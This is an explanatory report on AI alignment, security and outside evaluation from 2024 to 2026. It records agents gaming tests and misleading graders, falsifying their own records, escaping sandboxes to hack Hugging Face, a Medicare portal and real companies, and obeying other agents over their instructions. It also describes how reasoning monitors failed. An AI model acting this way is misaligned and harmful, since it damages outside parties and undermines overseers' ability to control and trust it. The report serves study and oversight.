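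A model that goes from 40% to 91% on an honesty test closes 85% of the gap to 100% (0.51/0.60). The study combines several tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another scores √(0.80 × 0.05) = 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give 42.5%.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

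For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the human proposals on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, and Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison.

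The study suggests that trial and error has become cheap. Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips they train on. One researcher, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, costs $1,200 for eight hours.

But the methods had an alignment tax. The study's appendix shows that the trained models got worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic describes the methods as improving safety "without degrading capabilities", but a method was rejected only if the drop was statistically clear, which took roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be noise, but all ten together probably aren't.

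The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The agents described what they were doing in their written reasoning, which made the cheating easier to catch, but a later model might not reveal its cheating this way.

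In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated behaviour test, compared with 72% for the released model.

The study partly supports the claim that safety research needs frontier models. Outsiders could repeat the main experiments, because the experiments used small open models, customers can rent the Claude model that ran the agents, and Anthropic has published its tools. But only Anthropic had an unfinished version of Opus 4.8.

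All of this depends on having a test for the problem. If a model has been switching off the logging on its computer, agents might find a fix in a weekend, but only after its developers have noticed the behaviour and built a good test for it. The study also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and each test for them would also take days. Meanwhile, AI is speeding up other research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

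### What to do with a decisive lead

Some people want a careful lab to gather resources for a pivotal act, here meaning one that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. The argument for it has four steps:

- Many groups will eventually be able to build AI that could kill everyone.
- One careless group is enough.
- Laws and persuasion will not stop all of them in time.
- So the first careful group to build very powerful AI should use it to stop the others.

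Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips. He offers it to show how powerful the AI would have to be, not as the plan he would choose.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in a 2022 essay that merely intending such an act does damage. Other labs and governments would have good reason to fear a lab with this plan, and therefore to race it or try to stop it. People inside the lab would also find it harder to trust each other, because so much would depend on who controlled the system.

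The race model supports Critch on the first point, because a winner's plan to shut the losers down by force would raise enmity close to 1, the level at which the race is most dangerous.

Critch also argued that even if the world needs some decisive change, it does not follow that one company should impose it. A lab could demonstrate the danger and help governments enforce limits, since governments have a legitimate authority that a company lacks. This depends on governments acting in time, which supporters of pivotal acts doubt.

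An AI that could stop every other lab might also help its owners take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. People who attempt a coup today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many may refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle. They describe three main sources of risk: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities.

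It recommends that labs instruct their models not to help with coups and have experts check the models for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that labs protect models from tampering, including by their own staff, and be open about what their systems can do. Labs should share powerful capabilities with several independent groups so that no one group has exclusive access.

That last request conflicts with the secrecy Yudkowsky wanted and with plans for a pivotal act, which require one project to have an ability nobody else can match. A lab could reduce the conflict by giving independent overseers access to a dangerous system without publishing it, but it would then have to trust them with its secrets.

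Karnofsky's list of projects also includes preventing secret loyalties. This becomes more urgent as models train their successors, because a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on. In the August experiment, Sonnet 5 produced the training data for Opus 4.8, and secret loyalty was not among the ten problems the study measured.

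## Security of models and of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

A lab's work to make a model safe protects nobody from a person who steals a copy and removes the safeguards. In 2024 the main security worry was that outsiders would steal models. By late 2026 labs also had to stop their own AI agents from breaking into other people's computers.

### What a thief gets

Many of a lab's safeguards are separate from the model's weights. If a customer asks for help with a biological weapon, a filter can block the answer, and the lab can close the account. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model on their own computers without the filter or the lab's oversight, and the lab cannot take the copy back. The model's trained habit of refusing is in the weights, but further training can remove it.

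Theft can also make a delay pointless. Suppose the lab in the invented case spends three months repairing the model that switched off the logging, and a thief copies it on the first day. The thief can use the unrepaired version the whole time.

In the 2013 race model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 can sustain a safety level of 0.5. If a rival catches up by stealing the leader's AI model, the safety level the leader can sustain falls to zero. That exaggerates the damage, because a thief doesn't get the staff and chips that will produce the next model. But a lab that plans to use its lead to improve safety still has to protect it.

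### RAND's five levels

RAND published the standard framework for protecting model weights in May 2024. The report defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should withstand. It also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which attackers could manage each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

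| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The hacking agencies of leading states, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

Some of the early steps are ordinary good practice, such as keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. SL5 requires much more, including completely isolated networks for research and special hardware that lets people use a model but not copy it.

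Labs don't publicly state which security level they have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This is one person's guess, but the scores for extreme security in Stein-Perlman's 2025 scorecard were also low. If the guess is right, a capable, determined government could probably steal a model from any of the labs.

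An online newsletter, *Securing AI from exfiltration*, describes the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to turn the top security level into a standard companies could adopt. It also notes that most of the best-known Chinese models have public weights, which their developers don't need to guard.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025 with a new model, Claude Opus 4, according to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. One half consists of filters against misuse. The other half protects the weights, and Anthropic lists four kinds of measure:

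- two people must authorise sensitive access, so that one dishonest or careless employee is not enough
- the company controls which software runs on staff computers
- changes to important systems go through a formal process
- limits on outgoing traffic restrict how fast data can leave

Limiting outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team more time to notice it. Anthropic had not yet set its limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, but it expected to do so. It said that setting limits had already forced it to learn where its data was going.

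The ASL-3 standard covered only non-state attackers. It excluded sophisticated insiders after a change Anthropic had made eight days earlier, so it differs from RAND's SL3, which includes insiders.

There were also gaps in what ASL-3 did cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after the launch. In 2026 unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected customers. Tom's Hardware blames a chain of breaches at suppliers. Unauthorised access is less serious than theft of the weights, because a company can cut off a user.

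### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent starts inside the lab with whatever access its task requires, and many copies may be running at once. Labs rely on containment, or keeping an agent's actions within the systems it is authorised to use. The usual tool is a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent can act without affecting anything else.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company failed to contain AI agents during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off its customer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with each other, but they gained both, and on 11 and 12 July they spread through Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.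 A week later they had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents had already got an answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

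Some agents refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Others had doubts but went ahead when another agent told them to.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents.
- **Late May:** An internal team sees the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **4–5 July:** Agents overload an internal service. The security team repairs it, but the people in charge do not know about the message board, and testing resumes.
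- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in.
- **19–20 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the break-in.

Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. A high-reliability organisation would have treated the late-May discovery as a near miss and investigated it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

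There may have been another episode. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers traced similar agent activity to a German wiki, where it stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff knew about the activity and shut the agents down. The company had apparently not disclosed the episode.

### Anthropic finds its own cases

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The models had been doing exercises against made-up companies and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection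 open.

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database of real records | Recognised that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems | Reasoned that it was in a simulation, and continued |
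| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real, and stopped |

The test environment belonged to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Evidently, security expertise doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake.

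The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. A fourth case, from January, supports the objection, because Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it in August while collecting records for an outside review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

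In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that the models believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's restraint may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

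Anthropic now describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before acting, the newer models always correctly wrote that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

Both explanations matter for prevention. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the connection had been closed. The same error would have been harmless if the model had stopped when it reached a real company.

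### The Medicare portal

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. There was already reason to doubt this, because in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The portal had blocked the agent from some of the information it was looking for. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The incident shows that an agent can start hacking during an ordinary research task. It does not refute Anthropic, because the model was a different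 company's and was an internal version without the usual public safeguards.

The notification was slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that an Australian government minister released at a senator's request.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the case during a review of billions of runs |
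| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |

The Australian government learned of the break-in 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to reach the affected organisations four days after starting its review, when its oldest known case was about three months old. On 10 November the Australian government accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

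### What the labs changed

Anthropic had begun its biggest security effort before any of these cases came to light. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that from early April the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That equals about 3% of its staff later that year. Some researchers also moved to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict criteria, which most had done by early summer.

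The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. But these measures didn't cover the test environments, especially those run by outside partners, and its models got out of those environments.

After the July incidents, both labs paused some testing and training, then brought in new controls.

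**Isolation.** OpenAI is building sandboxes and networks in which compromising one part should not be enough to gain internet access. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. It now tells outside testers to keep hacking tests offline by default and to check that the test environment is isolated before every test.

**Test design.** Testers should confirm that a task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a workaround. They should also name the systems that are off limits and instruct the agent not to access them. In its earlier prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false, and did not instruct it to stay off the internet.

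**Monitoring.** Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if it appears to be an escape attempt, then ends the task and alerts a person. For models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning during all training and testing that involves tool use. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

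OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor with hindsight from this incident, so a case its designers have not seen would be a harder test. Anthropic found that its new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitors also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The classifiers that block actions as they happen did catch it.

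A model that earns rewards by cheating in training may learn to cheat more widely. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic does not claim that cheating is the only cause.

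OpenAI froze changes to its training tasks for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty tasks stayed in use. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

These changes make Anthropic's 2025 decision about insiders seem dated. Anthropic had argued that few employees could steal a model. An agent that can escape a sandbox on its own has some of an insider's access and much of a skilled hacker's ability, and a lab may be running thousands of them. Anthropic now lists its own models escaping by hacking among the threats it has to defend against.

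### Slower research and harder access

Security measures take time that a lab could spend building its next model. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was tightening its controls "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported significant costs and delays. Some of the burden is easy to measure, such as the extra computing power for its new monitoring, but the effect on daily work is harder to measure. A researcher who could once install software in a minute may now have to wait for approval, and will be tempted to get around the rule.

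A lab that accepts these delays alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so security puts it at a competitive disadvantage, much as the alignment tax does. The difference is that a break-in can be expensive for the lab itself, so even a selfish company has some reason to accept the delays.

Security can also make tests less realistic, because a sealed sandbox may hide what a model could do with full internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access in some of its hacking tests, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took actions there that nobody had approved. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet. Anthropic still allows for tests that need a connection, but first wants to establish that the tester can detect and stop a run that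 exceeds its permitted limits.

Giving outside researchers access to unreleased models creates a harder conflict. Each organisation that tests a model adds a place where the model may run with its safeguards off, and all four of Anthropic's own reported cases happened in a partner's environment. But excluding outside researchers would also weaken security. Anthropic says testers from the American and British governments have "materially improved" the security of its systems.

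A lab can let outsiders run many tests of a model's behaviour through the lab's servers without giving them the weights. Studying the model's internal activity requires much deeper access. Anthropic's researchers examined this activity when they tried to work out whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation. To check their answer, an outsider would need that deeper access to one of the models Anthropic has most reason to guard.

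## Checks by outside evaluators, 2024 to 2026

In an external evaluation, people outside a lab test its models or review its conduct. Without it, the public has to take a company's word for what its models do. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) argues that developers should make claims other people can check. Somebody with the right records could confirm or refute "Our monitoring covers every agent that can use tools," for example, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check. The paper's recommendations include third-party audits and audit trails that record how developers built a system.

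### Five things a lab can open up

What an evaluator can confirm depends on what the lab lets them see. The right-hand column applies this to the invented case.

| The lab opens up | What an evaluator can establish | The model that switched off the logging |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | What the model does in the situations the evaluator thinks of | Whether it does this again, and how often |
| Internals, such as weights and activity | Some of how the model reaches its answers, and how it behaves after further training | Whether it seems to recognise that it is in a test |
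| Training records | When a behaviour began and what rewarded it | Whether a faulty training task rewarded it |
| Internal documents | What the lab knew, and whether it follows its own rules | Whether managers left it out of the risk report |
| Staff | What nobody wrote down, and where to look next | Whether an engineer had warned about it |

Most audits of advanced AI systems before 2024 relied on "black-box" access, in which evaluators see only a system's outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is not enough. "White-box" access to the internals lets an evaluator attack the model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further. They also want auditors to see code, data, documentation and the results of the lab's own tests. They suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards to protect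 secrets.

Evaluators who rely on outputs can miss rare behaviour. If a model switches off the logging once in every 1,000 runs, an evaluator who tries 500 runs has a 61% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More runs will not reveal the behaviour if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them.

In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an auditor whose company examines only systems' outputs disputes the paper's list of limitations, and thinks it comes from academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. Whether outputs are enough depends largely on the question. A few thousand decisions may show whether a bank's loan software rejects women more often than equally creditworthy men. Loan software is also unlikely to detect that it is being tested.

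Timing matters as well as access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo tests models for scheming, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is one of Casper's co-authors. Apollo would gain work if labs used embedded evaluators, but the attack supports its argument, since about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell.

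### Tests around a release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company has given outsiders early versions of its models to test since GPT-4. For GPT-5, some groups tested the model with and without its safeguards, and some could read its raw reasoning. Raw reasoning can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

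Sometimes outsiders review a lab's method instead of running their own tests. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations could repeat that experiment, so OpenAI showed outside reviewers its methods and results. It changed the experiment in response to their recommendations and explained why it rejected some of them.

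OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The contract terms and anything an unreleased model produced were confidential, so an evaluator who thought the terms unreasonable could not freely disclose them.

Government testers are funded differently, but they too depend on labs for early access to models. In November 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and its American counterpart published tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. The institutes had begun testing before the release and had got around most of the built-in safeguards they tested.

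In 2026, the British institute tested how well OpenAI's models could attack a practice network. OpenAI says the institute deliberately left the internet connection on so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. The institute also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. As an unplanned result of this design, the models took unapproved actions on the real internet. The institute learned something about the models' judgement as well as their skill, but the actions put outsiders at some risk.

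The institute also tests safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that this work and that of US government testers led to "concrete improvements". This is the company's own account, but it is at least a claim about effects, which the surveys and official menus could not provide.

OpenAI now recommends that evaluation reports give the exact system tested, its tools, the methods and resources the testers used, and how they checked their results. This is sensible because a model that fails a task in an hour without tools might complete it in a week with them, and the score alone would not show this.

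### Rivals test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. Both companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more false answers.

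Neither company presented the results as an exact comparison. Each had developed its tests mainly on its own models, so the tools and instructions may have been unfamiliar to its rival's models. Still, Anthropic published results in which a competitor's model did well, which is evidence that the exercise was more than advertising.

In the race model, rivals who learn how close they are may cut corners. This exercise carried little of that risk because both companies tested models that were already publicly available. A lab that tested a rival's unreleased models would learn more about their dangers, but also much more about the rival's progress. Commercial relations between the two companies were tense even without such testing. In late July, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety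 testing.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation of an accident so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers the Hugging Face attack. Two members of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds details of what OpenAI allowed.

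| Stage | What happened | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | OpenAI brought in the three researchers after linking the attack to its own agents | OpenAI |
| Scope | Seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July, leaving out the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and its planned fixes | OpenAI |
| Time | Two days from 29 July, then two more visits, making six days in all | OpenAI |
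| Access | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, which the researchers could study only at OpenAI's offices, and answers from staff | OpenAI, partly in response to requests |
| Analysis | The researchers searched the transcripts with the help of AI agents | The researchers |
| Wording | OpenAI could remove non-public information and suggest edits, while the researchers could describe their terms and say whether important material was missing | Both |
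| Publication | The report came out on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own, which the researchers had not seen | Both |

METR took no payment for the work.

The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point worked on something that originated with that agent. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest.

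Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done all this alone. If so, a lab that tests one agent at a time will underestimate what a large group of them can do.

They also found that agents had tried to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some false entries, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and the researchers saw no sign of attempts to fool people. But the transcripts were also the researchers' main evidence. The researchers found no case of an agent going back and deleting part of its record, but they could not rule it out.

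The researchers had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, although the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was examining. They never caught it lying but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Without it, they could not have covered so much in six days.

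More time would probably have changed the report. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the paper that the team learned major facts about how the agents organised themselves only on its last day at OpenAI. If OpenAI had not invited the team back after the first two days, its account might have been wrong in ways nobody would have noticed.

The scope of the outside review also drew criticism. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as calling the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The attorney general's claims are allegations, but the outside researchers had examined only part of one incident.

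METR has since proposed what a full investigation should cover. The Decoder reports that the investigation would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. METR concedes that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower early report to give the public the basic facts sooner.

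### Payment and choice

Outside evaluators need funding, and the labs have most of the money. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This prevents a lab from paying only for favorable results, but an evaluator who wants another contract still has a reason to please the lab.

Declining payment solves only part of this problem, because an evaluator also needs access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". A non-profit that declined payment could still worry about losing access after a harsh report.

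Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has closer ties to the lab. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but its managers presumably want to keep it.

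Transluce, a non-profit research lab, also needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends to OpenAI's offices. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to vet evaluators, who might take its secrets to a rival or handle them carelessly. But a company could use the same power to turn away someone known for asking awkward questions, and outsiders might struggle to tell why that person was rejected.

### What happens after a bad finding

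Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that they found several. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators had agreed not to reveal independently what OpenAI removed from it.

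OpenAI told the outside reviewers that it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked this. Keeping the details of a flaw private until it is patched makes sense, because attackers could use them, and perhaps the agents themselves could too. But someone outside the company could confirm a patch without publishing how the flaw worked.

In September, OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessments. One is that companies should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers follow a similar custom. The delay works less well for a finding like "this model deceives its users", which may have no quick fix and which customers would want to know before they buy.

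Talking to evaluators can also put employees' jobs at risk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to outside assessment. The dismissals are impossible to judge without knowing what the three shared, but other staff may now tell evaluators less even if OpenAI was right.

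### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can follow a model's development, read the records behind a decision and question the people who made it.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team such access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture and SecureBio, a group that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons. The company was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

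OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. Its post, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, calls them pilots.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring | METR sets its priorities within that run |
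| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and developers reward good results. METR will have versions of the model from different stages of the training run, along with records of what they did. This is far more information than outputs alone, and it could help METR find when a bad behavior began.

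The pilots still fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

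Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote where OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that evaluators would ideally have the same access to the company's code and infrastructure as an employee. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI itself wrote the footnote.

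Of the four evaluators OpenAI chose, Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. He welcomes the help with interpreting models and thinks all four choices are good. He criticizes OpenAI's announcement for omitting Altman's stronger pledge while citing the White House accord.

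### Checking a claim, and saying what is missing

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims, and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them and publish the outcome. This approach comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues wanted in 2020. One of the four claims in the OpenAI pilot is that, during internal use, models have not tried to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on them.

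A single clear case would refute that claim, but confirming it is harder. If Apollo finds no such case, its conclusion is only as reliable as the records it searched, and the Hugging Face investigation found agents falsifying their records. Apollo is therefore also examining whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Both Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. The 2025 contract excerpts, by contrast, made the terms confidential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

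Apollo is more restricted in publishing what it learns from conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model has been switching off logging. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing.

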